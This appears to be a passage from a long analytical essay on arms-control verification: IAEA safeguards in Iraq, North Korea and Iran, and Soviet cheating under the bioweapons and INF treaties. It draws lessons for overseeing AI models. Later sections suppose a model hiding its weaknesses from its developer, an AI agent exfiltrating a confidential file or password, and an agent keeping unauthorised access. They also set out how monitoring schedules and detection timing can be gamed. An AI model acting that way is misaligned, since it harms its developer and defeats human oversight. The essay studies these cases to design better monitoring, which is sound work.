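A comprehensive safeguards agreement is the standard contract between the IAEA and a treaty member without nuclear weapons. Under it, the state declares which facilities hold nuclear material and how much each contains. Inspectors then visit monthly, quarterly or yearly, depending on the material. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories, using the sampling and accountancy methods described earlier. They also compare the buildings with floor plans the state has submitted, which makes it harder to hide a room.

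Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If a container's seal is intact and the recordings show that nobody opened the store, inspectors can rely on the last count without repeating it. They call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". Since an opponent might tamper with the equipment, the agency also puts seals on its own cameras and tests its instruments.

These measures check whether a declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete. A comprehensive agreement lets the agency request a "special inspection" at undeclared places, but in practice it first needs credible evidence of a violation, and it has few ways to get that evidence without access. Kelley, who took part in the inspections of Iraq, Libya and South Africa, finds in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the agency has been reluctant to use this power, with only two minor exceptions in about fifty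 years, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993.

According to experts Baker cites, the negotiators who designed these agreements in the early 1970s left this gap partly because they expected national intelligence services to find and report secret plants. The case of Iraq showed that this expectation was flawed.

### Iraq before and after the 1991 war

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors went to Iraq's Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year. Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store there. Thorne (1992) recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these took up not much more than a quarter of the site. The inspections didn't cover the rest. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on nuclear weapons in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at other sites around the country, including a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim that also produced uranium. Kelley writes that the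 United States knew about the uranium but the IAEA did not.

Iraq left its declared material alone for most of this time. It did not plan to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor until its 1990 invasion of Kuwait provoked an international backlash, and it gave up the plan when bombing destroyed other equipment it needed. Safeguards may therefore have protected the material they covered while the weapons programme grew outside them.

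After Iraq lost the war, the ceasefire terms let inspectors go anywhere, question anyone and bring whatever equipment they wanted. An IAEA Action Team dealt with the nuclear programme, and a UN Special Commission dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. In its first declaration, on 18 April 1991, Iraq denied having any nuclear material that could be used in weapons.

The first nuclear team arrived on 14 May. Iraqi staff helped it find and measure the declared fuel, but the suspect buildings were empty. Someone had removed the equipment, burned records and, after the bombing, damaged some buildings further to hide the evidence. The team noticed that a site called Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, had a far larger electricity supply than such a factory would need.

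Outside intelligence explained this clue. Reconnaissance photographs showed that just after the inspectors left, Iraqis had dug up large discs near Tuwaitha. Experts who had worked on uranium enrichment in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya. The discs were electromagnets that Iraq was using to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The Americans had abandoned this method decades earlier.

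In late June, a second team went to the military camp where Iraq had taken the magnets, but the Iraqis refused to let it in. By the time they relented, three days later, the magnets were gone. The team soon learned where the magnets were and arrived without warning at a large camp. While guards argued with other inspectors at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through the back. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles.

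On 7 July, less than eight weeks after the first inspection began, Iraq admitted that it had worked on three methods of enriching uranium and had separated plutonium. It later revealed nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. Inspectors obtained proof of a weapons project in September, when they acted on intelligence and seized documents from two buildings in Baghdad, including a progress report on the design of a bomb. Iraqi authorities kept the inspectors in a car park for several days before letting them leave with the papers. In October, Iraq admitted to weapons research.

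Kelley estimates that the nuclear inspections took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995. By the end of 1992, most of the nuclear facilities had been destroyed. Inspectors with the same sweeping powers made much slower progress on biological weapons. Iraq admitted to making biological agents only in July 1995, and still denied putting them into weapons. It had hidden that programme within its declarations about chemical weapons, whereas the nuclear programme had thousands of employees and large, recognisable buildings.

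Iraq also obstructed inspectors in less dramatic ways. Its officials adopted the building numbers on the inspectors' American maps, then refused to explain how these matched the numbers in Iraq's own documents. Declarations sometimes worked against the opponent, however. Iraq accidentally revealed a centrifuge factory at Al Furat that Western intelligence hadn't known about. (Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas.)

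Access and intelligence improved at the same time, and Iraq had just lost a war, so nobody can measure how much each contributed to the inspectors' success. But neither access nor intelligence seems to have been enough alone. The first team could enter Tarmiya but didn't recognise what it was seeing, while the second knew where to look but couldn't get through the gate. Inspection also forced Iraq to move equipment that might otherwise have stayed hidden, which exposed it to satellites and cameras.

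### Why nobody believed Iraq later

In 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed chemical and biological weapons that the inspectors hadn't found. Iraqi officials later explained that they had feared an attack if they revealed weapons nobody knew about. But inspectors were trying to account for every rocket and warhead, and Iraq had destroyed the evidence it needed to prove the weapons were gone.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how further revelations made other countries less likely to lift their sanctions on Iraq, while continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. The UN resolution offered no automatic reward for compliance, because the Security Council would decide whether Iraq had done enough.

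In a later talk that draws on captured Iraqi records and the papers of officials and inspectors, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) traces the problem to a decision in spring 1991. Iraq's weapons scientists recommended declaring everything, but Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, decided to declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. After inspectors exposed this, every admission was also evidence that earlier declarations had been false. When Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq handed over the files it had been hiding, and sceptical governments cited them as proof that the country was always hiding something.

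The CIA concluded in October 1991 that Iraq was resisting inspection mainly to preserve its options for future weapons. Braut-Hegghammer considers this judgement sensible at the time, but finds that governments never seriously revisited it as Iraq gradually stopped hiding things. In 1992, UN inspectors privately told Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was essentially accounting.

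Saddam also struggled to make his own government cooperate. Ministers spent hours pleading with staff to obey genuine orders to help the inspectors. Some people hid centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. Senior officials doubted Saddam when he told them Iraq had no weapons. Inspectors who found a hidden document had no easy way to tell whether someone had disobeyed orders or the regime was deliberately deceiving them.

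Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors left. They returned in late 2002 and found no renewed nuclear programme, but the United States led an invasion in March 2003. The searches that followed found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that nothing is there if people think the opponent could have hidden things from it. Suppose a government is 90% sure that a state has secret weapons and thinks inspectors would miss them half the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should still be 82% sure. If it thought inspectors would miss the weapons only one time in ten, its confidence should fall to 47%. This assumes the government is willing to change its mind. Kelley reports that the Action Team believed American officials were repeating suspicions that the team had resolved years earlier.

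Overseers can also make the opposite mistake to false assurance and keep suspecting an opponent that has stopped cheating. Like false alarms, this can weaken deterrence by punishing compliance. Iraqi officials eventually decided that they would face sanctions with or without inspections, so they might as well refuse the inspections. An overseer that wants a former cheater to disclose its past cheating therefore needs to offer it something in return and preserve the evidence that could support the cheater's claims.

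### North Korea and the Additional Protocol

Material that North Korea had declared exposed its deception. In 1992, the first inspections under its safeguards agreement showed that it had separated more plutonium than it claimed. Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel removes any americium, and more then forms as one plutonium isotope slowly decays, so scientists can use the amount of americium to estimate when the separation took place. A state that lies about the history of its plutonium must therefore keep its account consistent with the samples.

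American intelligence also pointed to undeclared sites. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in 1993, but North Korea refused. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it accepted limits on its nuclear work in exchange for economic and security benefits. Baker notes that it complied for years, which probably slowed its progress. The agreement later collapsed. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Oversight had exposed a false declaration fourteen years before the test, but it could not make North Korea give up its programme.

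Iraq's secret programme, and to a lesser extent North Korea's, persuaded governments to give inspectors more power to look beyond declared material. In 1997, the IAEA adopted a model for an Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their comprehensive safeguards. The protocol requires those states to declare more of the activities that support a nuclear programme, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country, for example by wiping surfaces to collect microscopic particles of uranium.

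These powers have limits. A state can say it is unable to provide access to a particular location, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors some other way. The protocol is also voluntary. More than half of treaty members without nuclear weapons had adopted it by 2023, but many had not.

Inspectors still need to know where to look. Baker examined the four countries where the IAEA had investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The IAEA had discovered none of these facilities mainly through its normal procedures. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, it acted mainly or entirely on information from intelligence services, and in Iraq it had special powers after the war. The protocol's main advantage is that inspectors can investigate a tip before they have enough evidence to accuse the state of cheating.

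If the IAEA concludes that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it can relax inspections at the declared sites. This saves money and gives states a reason to cooperate, but it could also create false assurance if the conclusion is wrong. The agency doesn't reach that conclusion automatically. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force.

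Libya and Syria, which had comprehensive safeguards without the protocol, hid nuclear programmes from the IAEA. Libya bought thousands of centrifuge parts through a Pakistani smuggling network that Western intelligence was watching. In October 2003, Britain and other countries intercepted a shipment. Libya then gave up its programme and handed over drawings of a nuclear bomb that Western intelligence hadn't known Libya had. It had good reason to disclose them, since it was under heavy pressure and hoped to escape sanctions. After the United States and Britain lifted the sanctions, Libya became less cooperative.

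In Syria, the IAEA learned about a suspected secret reactor from intelligence services only after Israel had bombed it in 2007. Years later, the agency concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. False explanations can help inspectors by giving them more claims to check, and some of Syria's helped undermine its case. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had asked the supplier to stop deliveries after the bombing.

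### Iran before and after the 2025 strikes

Intelligence services also led the IAEA to Iran's first two secret nuclear plants, according to Baker. Iran declared a third, at Fordow, shortly before Western governments announced that they had found it, reportedly because Iran knew about the discovery. In 2015 Iran agreed to unusually extensive monitoring of its uranium mines, centrifuge production and nuclear purchases, and it applied the Additional Protocol.

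The United States withdrew from that agreement in 2018, and Iran openly expanded its enrichment. While the protocol was still in force, inspectors used it to take samples at three suspected sites, and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. This exposed undeclared activities but not their purpose. Iran struggled to explain the particles and cooperated too little for the IAEA to find out exactly what had happened at the sites.

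Iran later stopped applying the protocol, but inspectors continued to measure its declared uranium. Its stockpile included 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The head of the IAEA estimated that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspections hadn't prevented the stockpile from growing, but other governments had learned its size from them.

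On 12 June 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. In November 2026, the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the new plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

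*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since the strikes. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, but by then inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's stockpile for about seventeen months. The strikes had reduced Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but other governments no longer knew what had happened to the uranium it had already enriched.

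The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In November, Iran told the IAEA that talks about monitoring could not proceed under threat of further attacks, while the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling". After the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran also expressed concern about whether such information would be kept confidential. Iran could be refusing because it is hiding material for a bomb, or because it fears that inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets. Like Iraq, it may see danger both in disclosing information and in withholding it.

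### Successes, failures and missing cases

Baker reviewed the public record up to early 2023. The table separates comprehensive safeguards used alone from those that the Additional Protocol strengthened.

| Safeguards | Known failures | Known detections |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement alone | Secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria; weapons research in Yugoslavia; South Korean purchases for a weapons programme | North Korea's extra plutonium; Syria's suspected reactor, years after Israel bombed it |
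| With the Additional Protocol | No major failure | Undeclared nuclear activities in Iran; small past research projects in South Korea and Egypt |

No state is known to have acquired nuclear weapons while bound by a promise not to under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker also found no attempt to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Monitoring of nuclear tests has a good record too. The International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of sensors, detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The main uncertain case is a possible test in 1979, before the network existed.

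After June 2025, Iran's stockpile doesn't fit either column of the table. Iran may have moved some of the uranium to a secret plant, or all of it may be buried under bombed buildings. By Baker's method, this wouldn't count as a failure of the strongest safeguards, because Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol before the strikes. But that method leaves out an important way to defeat oversight, which is to stop accepting it. North Korea went further by leaving the treaty.

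The count also includes only cheating that eventually came to light. An inspection system that caught one cheat in ten would have a perfect public record if nobody ever learned about the other nine. We know about the failures in the table because something other than routine inspection exposed them, such as a war, an intelligence operation or a government's confession. An AI developer that reports no known failures of its monitors has the same problem unless it can independently find out what they missed.

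Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes have stayed secret. States that build a bomb often want others to know, either to deter enemies or to gain prestige, and new leaders sometimes reveal what earlier ones hid. These arguments are stronger for completed weapons than for programmes that a state abandoned or is still pursuing. Even finished weapons can stay secret for years. South Africa built several in the 1980s and announced this only in 1993, after dismantling them. It hadn't joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it built them, so they weren't a violation that safeguards should have caught.

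The Additional Protocol has also faced very few serious tests. Iran is the only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons while applying it, and inspectors detected some of its undeclared activities. But a protocol that detected only half of such cases would still have had an even chance of detecting this one. The lack of other known cases may mean that the protocol deters cheating, or that states with nothing to hide are more willing to adopt it.

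The road audits in Indonesia and the lotteries in Brazil used random selection to create a comparison group. Nobody has done this with nuclear safeguards. States that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty are a poor comparison group, because some stayed out to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. Comparing Iraq before and after 1991 doesn't isolate the effect of inspectors' new powers, because its defeat and the sanctions could also have changed its behaviour.

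Captured Iraqi records show what officials considered and rejected. After the inspectors left in 1998, some scientists proposed new weapons programmes. According to Braut-Hegghammer, their superiors told them not to proceed because the programmes would violate UN resolutions and risk punishment. This looks like deterrence, even though no inspectors were in the country. But Iraq had recently lost a war, was under severe sanctions and had seen inspectors uncover its earlier programmes, so the threat of punishment was unusually credible.

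## Soviet and Russian cheating under treaties with and without inspection

Nuclear safeguards have no good comparison group, but the Soviet Union comes close to providing one for inspection in general. In the late 1980s, it was bound by a ban on biological weapons that had no inspection system and a ban on medium-range missiles that had an unusually strict one. It violated the biological weapons ban on an enormous scale, while the most serious known violation of the missile ban came years later, after inspections had ended.

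### A treaty without inspectors

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site inspection and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both from the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony based on a history Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas. States signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. A few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

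The programme had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the same history, puts the workforce at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and most employees knew only a cover story. At one virus institute, about 30 of 4,200 staff were cleared to know that the work was for weapons.

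Outsiders had a clue in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk, and by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had gathered a good deal of intelligence. But it took a defector to convince their leaders, according to *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who went on all the later site visits. The defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the convention took effect. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he described an effort ten times larger than Western intelligence had estimated.

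Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it to American and British leaders. He agreed to let their specialists visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations over the terms gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare explanations. At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories by claiming a quarantine. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the staff said that some specialised milling machines were for grinding salt.

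Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. That September, Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its non-military biological sites, and British and American teams made four more visits in 1993 and 1994. They found large production areas in hardened buildings, test chambers and space for filling weapons. But when a suspect site shared its grounds with another organisation, Russia would open the neighbouring part only if the visitors gave up visiting a different site. Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the process collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three of those laboratories were still closed.

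The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites he knew, which made the rest of his account more credible. David Kelly thinks they also encouraged Yeltsin's admission. Some plants changed to peaceful work, although Russia's economic collapse may have contributed more to this than the visits did. The visitors never found conclusive proof, because the same equipment can serve peaceful and military purposes, and they depended on defectors to explain what they saw. One of those defectors, Kanatjan Alibekov, had taken part in the 1991 visits on the Soviet side and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

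### Missiles under inspection

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Each side declared the number, types and locations of its missiles. Inspectors checked these declarations and watched the missiles being destroyed. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives the totals as 1,846 Soviet missile systems and 846 American ones.

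After that, each side could make a fixed number of short-notice inspections a year, which fell from 20 to 10. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side also kept up to 30 inspectors living outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check the vehicles coming out.

The 1991 START treaty applied similar methods to long-range nuclear weapons, which it limited but did not ban. Its successor, New START, also provided for inspections, but Russia suspended its participation in them in 2023, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes.

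Baker found no known major failure of verification under these three treaties, but there was at least one serious lapse. Before signing the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union had given some SS-23 missiles to its East European allies. It did not declare these missiles, and they became known only in 1990.

| Treaty | Checks at the time | Main violation | Detected | Accused | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
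| Biological Weapons Convention | None agreed | Secret weapons programme from 1975 | Suspected from 1979, confirmed in 1989 | 1980 over Sverdlovsk, 1990 over the whole programme | Admitted in 1992, military sites never opened |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Satellites and other intelligence | Krasnoyarsk radar | 1983 | 1984 | Admitted in 1989, then dismantled |
| INF Treaty after May 2001 | Satellites and other intelligence | 9M729 missile | Tests from 2008, judged a concern by 2011 | 2013 in private, 2014 in public | Missile deployed, treaty ended in 2019 |

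The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and the United States called it a violation in January 1984. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, until they admitted the violation in October 1989. The radar was the size of a large building and certain to be seen, so the prospect of detection evidently didn't deter the people who ordered it.

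Russia took more care to hide the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. The INF Treaty let a country test a missile from a fixed launcher to ranges beyond 500 km if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 that way, then tested it from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test looked legal by itself, and the violation was clear only to someone who knew that both series involved the same missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) dates the start of development to the mid-2000s and the first deployment to December 2016.

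Russia first denied that the 9M729 missile existed and later insisted that it flew less than 480 km. The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019. The Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) records that inspections under the treaty ended on 31 May 2001. Longer inspections might not have helped, since the Votkinsk plant made ballistic missiles and a different company made the 9M729.

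### Whether inspection made the difference

All three violations in the table took place under treaties without on-site inspectors. If inspections deterred cheating, we would expect this pattern, but several other explanations would also fit it.

Missiles are easier to detect than biological weapons because they need large factories and their test flights show up on radar, whereas a biological weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, was therefore also the treaty where inspection would have worked least well, as the visits of the 1990s showed. Still, satellites alone couldn't have verified the INF Treaty, because the missiles it banned were small and trucks could move them at night.

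The Soviet Union also had more to lose by cheating on the INF Treaty than on the biological weapons ban. The INF Treaty had rid Western Europe of American missiles that could strike the Soviet Union, and a Soviet leader caught cheating risked bringing them back. The United States had already destroyed its biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had no similar benefit to lose. By the mid-2000s, Russian officials were complaining that China and other neighbours could build missiles that the treaty prohibited Russia from building. Russia's temptation to cheat therefore grew in the same decade that the INF inspections ended.

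A more sceptical explanation is that states accept inspection only for weapons they can do without. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical. The Soviet decision to expand its biological weapons programme just before signing a treaty without inspection fits this view. But the United States, which had already given up its own biological weapons, also agreed to drop inspection from the treaty, so a state can prefer weak verification without planning to cheat.

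Sceptics have more trouble explaining Gorbachev's decisions. He let foreigners count his missiles while he lied about biological weapons, so his general attitude to arms control can't explain the difference, though how much his military valued each weapon still could. But in November 1986, after talks on a chemical weapons ban had raised the prospect of foreign inspections at Soviet sites, the Politburo began discussing the biological programme. Leitenberg reports that it considered destroying the stockpiles and keeping everything else.

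Stockpiles are the hardest part of such a programme to explain to an inspector, and research is the easiest. If the prospect of visits prompted that plan, inspection would have made the programme less ready for use without ending it. The plan is weak evidence even of that, because the destruction apparently didn't start until late 1989. This history contains no other sign that Soviet leaders changed a forbidden programme because inspectors might come.

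### Why states refuse inspection

States rarely agree to inspection, even though it could make both sides safer. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspection open enough to prove compliance can also reveal secrets the inspected state needs for its defence. A state may therefore refuse inspectors even if it has nothing forbidden to hide.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort produces the weapons in a given period, and τ the chance that the watching state detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. The effort costs k, and the weapons would gain the arming state G compared with getting caught. A deal saves the two states S in total, which is the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. If we ignore the lower value of future payoffs, a deal can hold only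 if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating, and the left-hand side is the expected loss of the reward, which disappears if the other party detects the effort or the finished weapons reveal it.

When G is 60, S is 20 and k is 1, τ must be at least 17% if a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, and at least 44% if that chance is 20%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

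If access only made cheating easier to detect, the inspected state could allow enough of it to reach either figure, and a deal would always be possible. But suppose that any access giving more than a 30% chance of detection would also show the other side how to win a war. The two states could then make a deal on the slower weapon but not the faster one, even though both would be better off with a deal than with an arms race.

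Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships without inspectors because the ships took years to build in open shipyards. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspection, and Britain refused it partly because visitors would have seen how few supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s Iraq also feared that inspectors would expose its weaknesses. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff of the office that hid his weapons, but that office also protected him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while it was supporting plots against him.

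The INF Treaty shows that better design can ease the problem. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided they couldn't accept them at their own sites either. In the second round, the United States asked for access to a single production plant and developed a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. This arrangement would miss some violations, but both sides thought it was enough.

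Companies also have secrets to protect from inspectors. Russian teams visited two sites of the drug company Pfizer in 1994, after the US vice-president personally intervened to get them in. David Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm the company's business, but the industry's angry reaction helped persuade the United States to reject an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001.

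Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, refusals are hard to interpret because a cheating state can cite security as easily as an honest one. Their strongest evidence is what leaders said in private, such as recordings of Saddam's meetings and British cabinet papers, which inspectors rarely have at the time. The quarantine at Obolensk was an excuse and Saddam's fear for his safety was real, but the two refusals would have looked much the same to inspectors.

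### Inspecting a model instead of a state

An AI developer that inspects its own model avoids most of this problem because it doesn't need the model's consent. It can copy the model, run the copies through thousands of tests and examine their internal computations. A model that opposes its developer may have as much reason as Saddam to hide its weaknesses, but it can't keep inspectors out. The developer also benefits from learning how to control the model, the kind of knowledge that made inspection dangerous for Iraq. Access doesn't guarantee understanding, as the first inspection of Iraq's Tarmiya plant showed.

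The problem returns when inspection would expose someone else's secrets or require access to someone else's computers. A bank may forbid the developer to read what the model does with its customers' accounts. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it can't inspect the copies running on other people's computers. A government, an outside auditor or a rival country that wants to check the developer's claims may need access to models, code and data that the developer fears someone will steal.

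In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for ways to check large-scale AI development without revealing such material. One is a device, similar to the INF missile sensor, that intercepts the data passing between AI chips and confirms only that the chips did the declared work. They expect states could get around the hardware methods until researchers substantially improve them.

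Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about verifying an agreement not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They argue that a project to build it would look very different from civilian AI and have few ties to the rest of the economy. This seems doubtful if the project grows out of a company's ordinary models, trained in the same data centres that serve its customers. Inspecting it would then be more like inspecting a vaccine factory, which could also make biological weapons, than a missile plant.

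Baker and colleagues also propose whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology. They caution that results would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. The Soviet biological programme is a discouraging precedent, since it employed tens of thousands of people, yet the convention had been in force for more than fourteen years before Pasechnik defected.

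## Whether detection comes in time, and whether anyone acts on it

Pasechnik's defection exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme more than a decade too late to prevent it, and even then Russia never opened its military laboratories. An overseer can fail by finding a violation too late or by not doing enough about it.

### The timing condition

Let T_d be the time from the start of a violation until the overseer notices it, T_r the time from then until a response takes effect, and T_h the time from the start of the violation until the harm becomes irreversible. Detection comes in time if

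T_d + T_r < T_h

The response time includes working out whether the alarm is real, deciding what to do and doing it.

Suppose an AI agent starts copying a confidential one-terabyte file to an outside computer. The company has limited the connection to 100 megabits a second, so the copy will take about 22 hours. A monitor raises an alarm after 15 minutes, and staff cut the connection five minutes later. By then the agent has copied about 1.5% of the file, and if that fragment is useless, the company has prevented the harm.

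If the agent instead sends out a password, that takes less than a second, so the same monitor and staff are 20 minutes late. They can still change the password, but only a check before the agent acted could have prevented the leak.

The company can therefore meet the condition by reacting faster or by slowing the harm, as the limit on the connection did. When an opponent chooses its violations, the typical time to harm is a poor guide, so the overseer has to work out the fastest serious harm the opponent could cause.

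### How nuclear inspectors turn this into rules

The IAEA builds the condition into its inspection schedule. It starts from a "significant quantity", the same rough threshold for a bomb that it uses to set sample sizes. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn this material into the metal parts of a weapon. The timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should be able to detect that a significant quantity is missing. The agency's glossary gives these figures:

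| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the first two rows, the goal is longer than the conversion time. If a state took plutonium metal just after a monthly visit, the next visit could come about three weeks after it had finished the parts. The agency asks only that the two times be of the same order of magnitude, and the goal leaves no time for a response. The conversion time is a pessimistic estimate, however. It assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and it leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

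Breakout time is how long a state would take to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb if it stopped observing limits and ran its known plants as fast as it could. The governments that negotiated the 2015 agreement with Iran wanted to raise Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, mainly by limiting its centrifuges and stocks of enriched uranium. If inspectors visited monthly, a breakout time of a year would leave at least eleven months to respond, but a state with a breakout time of two weeks could finish between visits, however accurate the inspectors' measurements were.

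Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, gave the Senate a more general test when it considered the INF Treaty in 1988. He considered verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Verification can pass this test even if inspectors miss a minor violation, but it fails if they prove a major one only after it has succeeded.

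Nuclear safeguards have a better record by Nitze's test than by a count of what inspectors found. Baker notes that inspectors repeatedly missed secret plants, but that each of the weapons programmes involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Building a bomb took these states years, so even a late discovery, often by an intelligence service, could still come in time, though Iraq nearly succeeded.

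### When every day of delay pays

Some violations do harm gradually, with no single moment at which it becomes irreversible. For example, an agent that keeps unauthorised access to a computer may gain a little more every day until someone notices. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty study this kind of violation in *Playing for time* (2005), where the payoffs depend on how long the violation goes undetected.

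Suppose an overseer always inspects at the end of the year and can add one inspection during the year, which the opponent will see happen. Any inspection uncovers a violation that has already begun. If the extra inspection comes after t months, an opponent that starts on the first day goes undetected for t months, and one that waits until the extra inspection is over goes undetected for 12 − t months. The overseer does best with t = 6, which limits the opponent to six undetected months either way. With k extra inspections at equal intervals, the limit is 12/(k + 1) months.

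The overseer can even publish these inspection dates. In Dresher's game, an opponent that knew the date of the inspection could escape by violating in another period. Here the violation is still in progress when the next inspector arrives, so an opponent that knows the date learns only how long it has before the inspection.

A secret date helps if the opponent can't see whether the extra inspection has already happened. The overseer should then pick a date at random from the first 7.6 months, with later dates more likely. This reduces the opponent's expected gain from six months to about 4.4 months (12/e).

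The overseer always finds the violation eventually, so deterrence depends on how long the violation lasts before it is found. If the opponent gains g a month from a violation and the penalty for getting caught is P, public inspections less than P/g months apart will deter it. If the penalty equals three months' gains, inspections must be less than three months apart. An overseer that can't increase the penalty can still deter violations by inspecting more often.

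### What happens after detection

All of this assumes that the overseer responds to what it finds. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, questioned that assumption in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND study. He argued that the risk of detection probably won't deter violators unless they fear that the consequences will outweigh their gains. He returned to the problem in *After Detection* (1961), a *Foreign Affairs* article. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) calls this the fundamental question about compliance with arms control.

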